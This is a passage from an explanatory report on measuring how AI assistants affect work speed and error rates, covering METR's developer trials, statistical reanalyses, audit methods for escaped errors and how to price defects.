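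Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tools they liked, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they could not use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens. They submitted the finished code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and then made any changes the reviewer wanted. They reported the time they spent before and after review, and the trial's result is based on the total.

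Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Developers used no AI on 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of making AI available, which is also what a firm does when it buys licences.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, which was still about 39 percentage points too optimistic. Becker and colleagues also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions were even less accurate. The economists predicted savings of 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

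The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would change those times. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and perhaps people mistake easier work for faster work. The 11 hours a week that workers in the *Work AI Index* said they saved is the same kind of estimate, made without timing the work or comparing it with work done without AI. One trial with 16 people cannot supply a correction factor for such surveys, and their errors may not always run in the same direction.

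Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- the developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew the code very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions
- it did not know the unwritten conventions of each project

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six of the explanations and could not settle the other ten. They say their results are consistent with a substantial speedup for someone starting a small program from scratch, without a big codebase, deep knowledge of it or many unwritten conventions to respect. They also expected better models to speed up developers like those in their trial.

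### One data set, several answers

The 19% depends on two choices that the analysts made after the work was done. One is the kind of average, since two correct calculations from the same data can give opposite answers about whether AI saves time. If one task takes 30 minutes by hand and 60 with AI, and another takes 240 minutes by hand and 180 with AI, the ratios of AI time to manual time are 2 and 0.75. Their geometric mean is √(2 × 0.75), or 1.22, so AI makes the typical task 22% longer. But the total time falls from 270 minutes to 240, a saving of 11%.

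The analyst must also choose whether to correct for chance differences between the groups. In METR's trial, the tasks in the AI-allowed group were a little bigger. The developers' time forecasts, made before random assignment, averaged 116 minutes for that group and 106 for the other. An analyst can use these forecasts to adjust for the difference.

Lijo, an independent researcher, reran the analysis on METR's public data in October 2026 with both choices made both ways. He calculated the intervals by leaving out one developer at a time:

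| Extra time with AI allowed | Adjusted for forecast length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (the typical task) | 18.8% (−0.2 to 41.6) | 23.0% (0.8 to 50.0) |
| Ratio of average times (total hours) | 24.0% (0.4 to 53.2) | 33.7% (8.7 to 64.4) |

The adjusted figures are better because they correct for a chance imbalance that shows up in the forecasts. Of the two averages, a cost estimate should use the ratio of average times, which is 24%, because a firm pays for total hours. The familiar 19% is a sound answer to a different question. Dividing one group's average by the other's without adjustment gives 34%, which is too high. Becker and colleagues reported the 34% themselves and explained why they preferred the regression. According to Lijo, the 24% is higher than the 19% because times varied more with AI allowed, so the long jobs pulled the average up further.

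His interval for the 19% slowdown just includes zero, while METR's does not. With only 16 developers, the interval depends on the statistical method. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

These intervals cover only chance variation within one trial. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what would happen if researchers repeated the trial elsewhere and the true effect varied as much between trials as it does in medicine and economics. New trials could then plausibly find that work with AI takes anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The reanalysis estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed people down on average. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed variation, because a single trial cannot show how much trials differ, but they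 are a reason to be cautious about applying the 19% figure to another firm.

### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Lijo calculates that METR's design reached 80% power only for effects of about 25% or more, which is larger than the effect the trial found. To detect a 10% effect with the same power, METR would have needed about 1,350 tasks and, if developers were added in proportion, roughly 88 developers. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, their pay would come to about $400,000, compared with about $74,000 for the original trial. Many firms would want to know about a 10% effect, since it is worth four hours of a 40-hour week.

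Detecting a change in the error rate takes a larger sample than detecting a change in time, because each task yields a time in minutes but only a yes or no on whether a mistake got through. If 10% of tasks done without AI go out with a mistake, a trial needs about 1,770 tasks in each arm, or 3,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that all tasks are independent of one another. Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 400 tasks in total.

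A trial large enough to measure speed will often find no significant difference in quality. A trial of 246 tasks could easily miss an increase in errors that costs more than the time saved, though readers tend to take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that quality did not change. Researchers should publish the confidence interval around the difference in error rates, which is more informative than whether the difference is significant.

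### The repeat that did not work

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable signal. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new recruits from a more varied set of projects did more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

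Both results are consistent with no effect, and the larger one comes from only ten people. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that cited the larger result to claim that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, but left out METR's warning about the data.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) found that a growing share would not join a study that barred them from using AI on half their tasks, so the trial missed the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant.

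METR concludes that the true time savings for these developers are probably larger than its estimates. A small share of missing work is enough to matter. Suppose that the new recruits withheld tasks worth a quarter of their normal hours, and that AI would have halved the time on those. The 4% saving on the rest would then become a saving of about 15% overall. Both numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows how much work the developers held back. (The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks.)

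METR considered the trial's other faults less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the hardest of these tasks, the remaining times without AI would be too short, and AI would look less helpful than it is. Some had difficulty saying how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while an AI agent ran. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the trial did not always compare times for equivalent work.

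This kind of selection would also distort a measured error rate. Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to do best, and AI presumably makes fewer mistakes on those. An audit of the remaining tasks would then overstate how often AI-assisted work goes wrong.

### Total time and the cost of errors

METR's trial measured the total time developers took on each task, so even a flawless version of it would not have isolated the cost of errors. That total includes time spent prompting and waiting, and it is reduced by any typing the AI saves. In the usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. If they had spent no time on this and nothing else had changed, those tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than the ones done without AI.

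The recordings are a better source than the headline result for time spent checking AI output, but labelling them takes a lot of work. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of video at a resolution of about ten seconds. They then dropped 54 of the 128 recordings because the file was damaged, the developer had broken the rules, or the recorded time differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported.

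Time spent on fixes after code review is the closest measure in the data of the cost of mistakes in code that developers submitted. Lijo found that this time rose by 5.2 minutes a task when AI was allowed, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more, based on the 230 tasks for which developers recorded it. At $150 an hour, the extra time would be worth $13 a task, or $30 at the upper end of the interval, not counting the reviewer's time. The data do not capture mistakes that the reviewer missed. Becker and colleagues say that accepted code in these projects rarely contains mistakes, which is believable given the strict reviewers, but the trial did not test it.

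### Trials that graded the work

Some trials have graded people's work as well as timing it. In the trial of physicians that Lijo tabulates, GPT-4 raised reasoning scores by 6.5% (interval 2.7% to 10.2%) and added about two minutes to each case.

An AI assistant's excess error rate can be positive or negative depending on who would otherwise have done the job. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science tasks outside their skills, after giving some of them access to ChatGPT and training in it. The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the others on three tasks but did not match expert data scientists. The assistant therefore reduced errors if the firm would otherwise have had the same consultants do the work without it, but probably increased them if the firm would have used its data scientists.

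Graders cannot rely on automatic tests or on workers' own judgments of their work. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests attached. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* cites a study in which people with AI help wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, so workers can misjudge the quality of their work as well as their speed.

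Code that looks fine can also be expensive to change later. Researchers can test for this by giving the finished code to a new group of developers to extend. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment of this sort that found no penalty for code written with AI. It also cites work in which AI-generated code left developers understanding less of their own software. In a randomized trial with 52 developers, described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), AI assistance also lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when developers used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. Developers who understand less may check code less well later, and a trial that ends when the code is delivered does not measure that effect.

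Field evidence from companies is much larger in scale, though it is not randomized. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Because the firms adopted coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted with changes over the same months at firms that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. After firms adopted AI agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Finished output, measured by resolved work items and completed projects, did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase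 of more than 12%.

The extra revisions are the most useful finding for estimating error costs, because they point to new rework that falls partly on people other than the author. The records cannot show how much of this rework was due to mistakes. Reviewers may have become stricter with code they knew came from an agent, or larger changes may draw more comments.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after AI agents arrived in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient in both groups, so Awan attributes the trend to software development in general. Without the comparison group, it would have been easy to conclude that working with agents had made developers less careful. The adopters did test slightly more than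 before. However, developers in the comparison projects may have been using AI assistants privately, so AI could still be behind the shared trend.

### When few people will work without AI

METR lists several ways to deal with developers' reluctance to work without AI. It could run short, intensive trials, perhaps at higher pay, so that giving up AI is bearable. It could return to fixed tasks, which participants can't hold back but which make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them would decline to take part, and the trial would lose statistical power.

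Another option is to replace the group without AI with an estimate. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take a person by hand, then timing people who do them with the latest AI. It estimates a cost of around $10,000 for every new model, based on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. Developers' forecasts separate long jobs from short ones well enough, but if they are all 30% too high, the speedup will be overstated. And although people can guess how long a job would take by hand, they have little basis for guessing how many mistakes they would have made.

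Trials can also compare one AI with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Because everyone worked with an AI, nobody had to refuse to take part to avoid giving it up. But the pilot cannot show how either group compares with people working by hand, so a trial like it cannot produce an excess error cost.

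A firm can let everyone use the same model and randomly assign how the work is checked. For example, it could give a random half of its contracts a second reader and have graders who do not know which contracts those were count the remaining mistakes. The firm then compares the losses that the extra reading prevents with the hours it takes. The sample has to be large, but the tasks are ordinary work that the firm would be paying for anyway, so the main extra costs are the second reader and the grading.

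A firm about to introduce a new tool can also randomize when each team gets it. If it plans to give an AI agent to 40 teams, it can randomly choose 20 to start in January and give the rest access in April. Employees who would refuse to give up AI may well accept a three-month wait for something they have never had, and the waiting teams keep their existing tools. This turns the comparison that Chen and Stratton had to find in company records into an experiment. The experiment measures the new agent against the old tools, but only for work done before the last teams get access. The firm will miss mistakes that take a year to surface unless it records which team did the work and when.

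## Finding the errors that get past review

A randomized trial allows a fair comparison of work done with and without AI, but it measures escaped errors only if someone checks the finished work for them. Checking takes expert time, so analysts often instead use the error rate from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to score models. But if a model fails 20% of a benchmark's problems, the share of a firm's work that goes out with mistakes could be higher or lower than 20%.

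The rate of costly errors in real work could be lower than the error rate on a benchmark, because people fix many errors when they read drafts and some of the rest, such as an awkward heading, never cost anyone anything. It could be higher because benchmark problems are self-contained, while real requests can refer to last year's file or to a phone call that nobody wrote down. Automatic grading also finds only the faults that the test writers anticipated.

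The earlier example of AI-written code that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified but that maintainers would have rejected comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points higher by the tests than by the maintainers' judgment. Some rejected changes were only untidy, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, so a strict auditor and a lenient one would count quite different numbers of errors. METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, which human developers usually get. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, which published the benchmark, recommended a replacement in *Why SWE-bench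 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, which usually means that models have seen the problems during training.

### Auditing finished work

In an audit of escaped errors, graders assess the version that the client or colleague received after the worker finished checking it. The analyst first writes down what counts as an error. Lijo's default is whatever the task's owner would send back. If the analyst uses that definition, a page of examples from past jobs helps graders apply it consistently.

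The analyst draws pieces at random from everything that went out, including work done by hand. Staff should not pick the pieces, since few people would submit their worst work. A firm that cares most about rare, high-stakes jobs can sample those more heavily and weight the results to match their real share. To estimate the excess error rate, the pieces should come from a randomized trial.

To keep the audit blind, somebody has to remove file names, comments and formatting that reveal the assistant's involvement. Graders may still recognize its style, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess which pieces involved AI. If they guess right much more often than chance, their opinions of AI may have affected the grades.

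Graders also need to record severity, because a later step will attach a price to each kind of error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a workable scale. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much harm it could do a patient if nobody corrected it. Those scores describe drafts, so an audit of errors that got past review would apply the same scale to the signed notes.

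Two graders should mark some of the same pieces independently. The share on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability when errors are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two graders mark 100 reports. Both flag the same 6, each flags another 5 that the other passed, and both pass the remaining 84. They agree on 90% of the reports, but because each flagged 11%, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89, or about 80%. Kappa is therefore 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The graders need to go through the ten disputed reports together and sharpen their definition of an error before they grade hundreds more.

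Disagreement between graders distorts the result in a predictable way. If graders flag a share *s* of the faulty pieces and wrongly flag a share *f* of the sound ones, then

*Measured error rate = f + (s − f) × true error rate*

With *s* at 70% and *f* at 10%, a true rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% is measured as a rise from 16% to 19%. Both measured rates are too high, and the measured rise is 3 points instead of 5. Lijo notes that an audit which misses the same share of errors in both groups shrinks the difference toward zero and cannot create one. But an audit can create a false difference if graders are better at spotting the kind of mistake one group tends to make. This is quite possible, since people and language models make different mistakes.

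METR tested its reviewers by slipping in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated them 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR corrected for these rejections by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50% and narrows the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 35 points to 24. The division is right only if maintainers never accept a bad change, and nobody checked that.

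### What a clean audit proves

A firm that audits 100 pieces and finds no errors has not shown that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *q* and the pieces are independent, the chance that all *n* audited pieces are clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for small rates it comes to

*Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 100 clean audits the error rate could still be 3%, and a firm needs 299 clean audits to show that it is below 1%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. Experts in GDPval took 109 minutes per review, and at that rate 299 audits would take about 543 hours. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take ten times as long.

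The rule assumes that graders catch every error. If they notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. The limit applies only to the kind of task and the model version that the firm audited, so finding no errors in fifty summaries of board minutes is no evidence about the error rate in tax advice.

### Errors that both reviewers missed

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch of contracts, another finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 20 − 12, or 38 different errors. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 30, which is 40%. If that is also the share of all errors that the second reviewer catches, then the 20 they found are 40% of the total:

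*Total errors ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50*

So both reviewers missed about 12 errors. From the same numbers, the first reviewer appears to catch 60% of errors and the second 40%. The firm can use these catch rates to correct the error rates from pieces that only one of them read.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently, in the sense that an error found by one is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. That is rarely quite true, because some errors are easy for both to spot, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the contracts also contained 25 errors that neither reviewer could have noticed, the counts would still be 30, 20 and 12 and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 75. Missing clauses are a likely example, since *For the record*, a review of research on clinical notes drafted from speech, reports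 that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

Reviewers with different specialities bias the estimate upward, because their lists will hardly overlap if one checks the arithmetic and the other the legal wording. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm each item before the lists go into the calculation. Even when the assumption holds, an overlap of only 12 errors makes the estimate imprecise, and the true total could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 60.

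### Planted errors

Another way to test reviewers is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many they catch. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and also find 40 real ones, a simple estimate is that they catch 80% of all errors, so the drafts had 50 real errors and 10 got through.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 20 primary care physicians, as summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before sending them. On average they failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy. Because the study had no group answering messages without AI, it cannot show whether AI drafts lead to more errors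 than physicians make alone.

Review worked much better in research that *For the record* cites, where human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That removes nearly nine errors in ten, compared with one in three for the patient messages. Some of the difference is probably because a physician checking a note has just heard the conversation, while checking a reply to a message may mean opening the patient's record. This is a reason not to apply the detection rate from one task to another.

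Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones, because the person planting them has to think of them first. In Lijo's experiment on financial briefs, AI reviewers that checked at least one figure caught 89% of the errors he made by pasting in another company's number, which left a visible duplicate, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder, and four bad drafts in 18 is enough to make someone suspicious. In the contract example, if reviewers caught 60% of real errors, not 80%, there would have been 67 real errors and 27 would have escaped, almost three times as many as the simple calculation gives. A firm should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes that clients have reported, and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

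### When checking pays

Detection depends on effort, and Lijo's model of checking, which came up earlier in connection with review time, turns that into a formula. If a draft contains at most one error that matters and each minute of looking is equally likely to reveal it, then after *V* minutes the chance of having found it is

*Chance of detection = 1 − exp(−V ÷ k)*

where *k* is the average time needed to find it. If *k* is five minutes, five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors, ten catch 86% and fifteen catch 95%.

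The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q* ÷ *k*, where *q* is the share of drafts that contain one. Finding it replaces the downstream loss *c* with the repair time *R*, both in minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *q* is above

*Threshold = k ÷ (c − R)*

In Lijo's example, a check takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten minutes, and unwinding one that escapes takes ten hours. Checking therefore saves time only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below that threshold takes 352 audits with no errors.

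Above the threshold, a sensible worker keeps checking until the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to 0.85%, then stops. The escaped-error rate is then the same whether the model errs in 10% or 30% of drafts, so a better model saves time but doesn't reduce the errors left in the finished work. Easier checking does reduce them. If links from each figure to its source halved *k*, both the threshold and the share of errors that escape would halve. These results come from simple assumptions. Lijo found that they hold only approximately if the checker stops at the first error, and that the formula for checking time fails if the chance of finding an error changes during the search.

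In the model, a drop in checking time can also be bad news. Suppose an assistant errs in 10% of drafts but the worker using it believes the rate is 1%. With Lijo's numbers, this worker checks for less than a minute, while someone who knew the true rate would check for about 12. Counting repairs, the worker saves about 12 minutes per task. But 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, and at 600 minutes per error, the firm loses about 46 minutes per task to the extra errors. A timesheet would record a gain of 12 minutes, while the firm as a whole loses 34. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since a worker who thinks the assistant errs ten times more often than it does wastes only about seven minutes per task.

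### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested this prediction on AI systems that check other AI systems' work. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a one-page brief with nine figures for three companies and could look up the correct value of any of them. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

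In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true rate checked every figure in all 40 briefs and caught every error. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of downstream loss, using the values in the instructions.

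The reviewers had followed their instructions sensibly, since the stated error rate of 3% is below the 4.5% at which a full check is worth its cost. Whoever supplied the false rate caused the losses. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the errors escaped because reviewers looked up too few lines, not because they misjudged what they found. Warning reviewers to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

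Almost all the reviewers checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that they would check a little more as the stated rate rose. The experiment used a single reviewer model and planted errors, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people. He had hoped to compare the planted errors with natural ones, but a smaller model made no mistakes in 140 briefs. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, its error rate on this task is below 2.1%, so at these prices nobody needed to check its work. A reviewed draft would have cost the firm in this example 2.2 times as much as one that Sonnet wrote alone and taken 3.2 times as long, with no benefit.

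### Why people check too little

Workers can check too little even when they know exactly how often the assistant errs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it to an AI, and delegating it and then checking. The worker and the employer both weigh success against effort, but they value them differently. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegating without checking therefore makes the work worse, but it can still be the best choice for a worker who loses little if the task fails.

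This differs from Lijo's explanation, in which a worker who counts the full cost of errors checks too little only because of misplaced trust. The two explanations are consistent if the *c* in Lijo's threshold is the loss that the worker personally expects to bear. If the worker expects to bear 60 of the 600 minutes lost, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and an honest, well-informed employee will hand over drafts unchecked although 8% of them are wrong. Making the employee answer for mistakes might change that, but publishing the assistant's true error rate would not.

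Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also find that workers switch abruptly between these ways of working, so two people with nearly the same skill at checking can behave very differently. Better AI can lower the quality of some people's work by leading them to delegate without checking, while people who are good at checking gain. An average over all staff can hide both effects, so an audit should report results by worker, or at least by type of job.

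Some evidence from studying people suggests that a better assistant can lead to worse checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that needed mathematical ability, and scored their judgments against the applicants' results on an international skills survey. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI recommendations or ones that were about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, and recruiters knew which kind they had. Those with the 85% version spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI more often and judged less accurately than those with the 75% version. The accuracy gap was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that took account of how confident the recruiters were, but not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the gap.

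Recruiters with either imperfect version still did better than those with no AI, and recruiters with perfect recommendations did best. Dell'Acqua tested predictive algorithms, not language models, on one task, so it would be rash to choose a worse assistant because of this result. But the experiment shows that an assistant's accuracy alone does not determine how many errors get past review.

People also tend to accept suggestions they have seen. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's suggestions on questions where it had low confidence adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones. How the assistant presents its answer also affects how well people review it. The fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did best when they saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from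 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI would have judged correctly and did not fall on claims it would have got wrong. Explanations may make review worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who read an explanation written by a language model accepted the AI's answers more often and trusted it more. An audit should therefore record which version of the interface people used, along with the model.

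### Code records as a substitute for an audit

Software firms can gather evidence more cheaply from their version-control systems, which log who changed each line and when. An analyst can use these logs to count how often developers revert (undo) a change, how many bug reports follow, how often a release fails, and how soon someone has to modify the new code. These records cover years of work, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

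Studies that follow AI-written code after a project accepts it disagree. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarizes several. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people survive longer than lines from any of the five agents they studied. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines disappear at about the same rate as people's but attract more bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that changes by agents were more likely to need a fix within 30 days, with an odds ratio of 1.62. If 10 in every 100 human changes needed such a fix, about 15 in every 100 agent changes would.

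Rahman and colleagues then tested how much of the disagreement comes from the method. They analyzed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code whichever method they used. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks alone, the result depended on the method. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines at once, so the lines aren't independent. After they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

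Survival is also a loose measure of error. Developers modify sound code to add features, and faulty code can go unchanged for years because nobody runs it. Analysts often search the descriptions of changes for keywords to separate bug fixes from other changes, but this is unreliable. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agreed with human labels with a kappa of only 0.38, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for language models. In their earlier study, the keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their work, which inflated one category of AI changes. Bug reports are also unreliable. Earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite found a third of them misclassified.

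*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public code, has more favorable results for AI. Developers reverted 1.1% of the changes by Anthropic's Claude Code, a rate 32% lower than for human changes. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from an AI less often than AI's share of all changes would predict. But that test counts only fixes by people, so it may leave out most of the repairs to AI code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's change was fixed, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time. The census also found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's changes, 1.32 times the human rate, but that may only mean that developers often ask it to fix bugs.

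A single figure for "AI code" may not mean much. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 code changes for 90 days, 33,596 of them made by five commercial agents and the rest by people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the human developers.

Attributing a particular bug to AI is harder still. Public projects rarely record who wrote what, so researchers infer it from account names and labels. Rahman and colleagues read 325 changes labeled as agent-written in a widely used data set and found that agents had done substantial work on 88.9% of them, while people had actually written 6.2%. The 88.9% includes the 21.8% of all changes that people and agents both worked on. Even with perfect records, a tool that traces a bug to the change that introduced it can give a different answer depending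 on the algorithm it uses to compare versions. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, switching the algorithm changed the answer for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. A faulty line may also come from a faulty request that the agent followed correctly.

A firm can have its tools mark AI contributions when they happen. It can then draw a random sample of bug reports, have two engineers trace each bug to its cause without seeing the marks, and compare AI's share of the bugs with its share of the work in the same projects over the same months. Failures after release matter most but are usually too rare for this comparison. A firm that has 20 in a normal year can expect the count to vary by four or five from chance alone, so a rise to 25 after it adopts an assistant could easily be due to chance.

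## Putting a price on an error

A firm that has audited its work knows roughly how many errors got past review. To turn that count into money it needs a defect-cost model. The analyst sorts errors by kind and severity, gives each class a unit cost (the average downstream loss from one escaped error of that class) and multiplies by how often the class occurs:

*Downstream loss = sum over all classes of (pieces of work × escaped-error rate × unit cost)*

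The arithmetic is simple. Most of the difficulty is in the unit costs, because few firms have measured their own and it is tempting to use someone else's figures.

### Sorting errors before pricing them

Suppose a firm sends out 10,000 reports a year and has worked out the following numbers, all of them invented:

| Class of error | Escaped without AI | Escaped with AI | Unit cost | Change in yearly loss |
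|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or formatting slip | 1,000 | 800 | $2 | −$400 |
| Wrong figure in an appendix | 90 | 120 | $90 | +$2,700 |
| Wrong figure in the main findings | 6 | 10 | $6,000 | +$24,000 |
| All | 1,096 | 930 | | +$26,300 |

With the assistant, the firm lets through 166 fewer errors but loses $26,300 more. An analyst who skipped the sorting would multiply the 166 errors avoided by $78, the average cost of an error with AI, and report a saving of about $13,000.

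A small share of errors can cause most of the harm. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, cite the failure history of nine large IBM products, in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. They also attribute 80% of avoidable rework to 20% of the defects.

The total is unstable because it depends so heavily on a few errors. In the invented firm, four errors account for nearly all of it, and chance alone could produce six in one year and ten in the next. An audit of 300 reports would most likely find no wrong figures in the main findings, since the expected number is 0.3. An audit can show how often common errors occur, but the frequency of rare and serious ones has to come from incident records, which the next section covers.

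The frequency and the unit cost also have to refer to the same errors. Suppose a firm estimates from an audit that it has 500 escaped errors a year, clients complain about 25 of them, and the firm spends an average of $400 putting each complaint right. Multiplying 500 by $400 gives $200,000, but the firm spent only $10,000. The unit cost to use with the audit's count is $20, because the other 475 errors cost the firm nothing, though they may have cost clients something that the firm's records won't show. This mistake is easy to make because the audit and the repair records usually come from different departments, which define errors differently.

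### Where unit costs come from

There are four usual sources, and they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repair records | Time and money the firm spent putting errors right | Losses to clients and the public |
| Claims | Payments to people who complained or sued | People who suffered a loss and never claimed |
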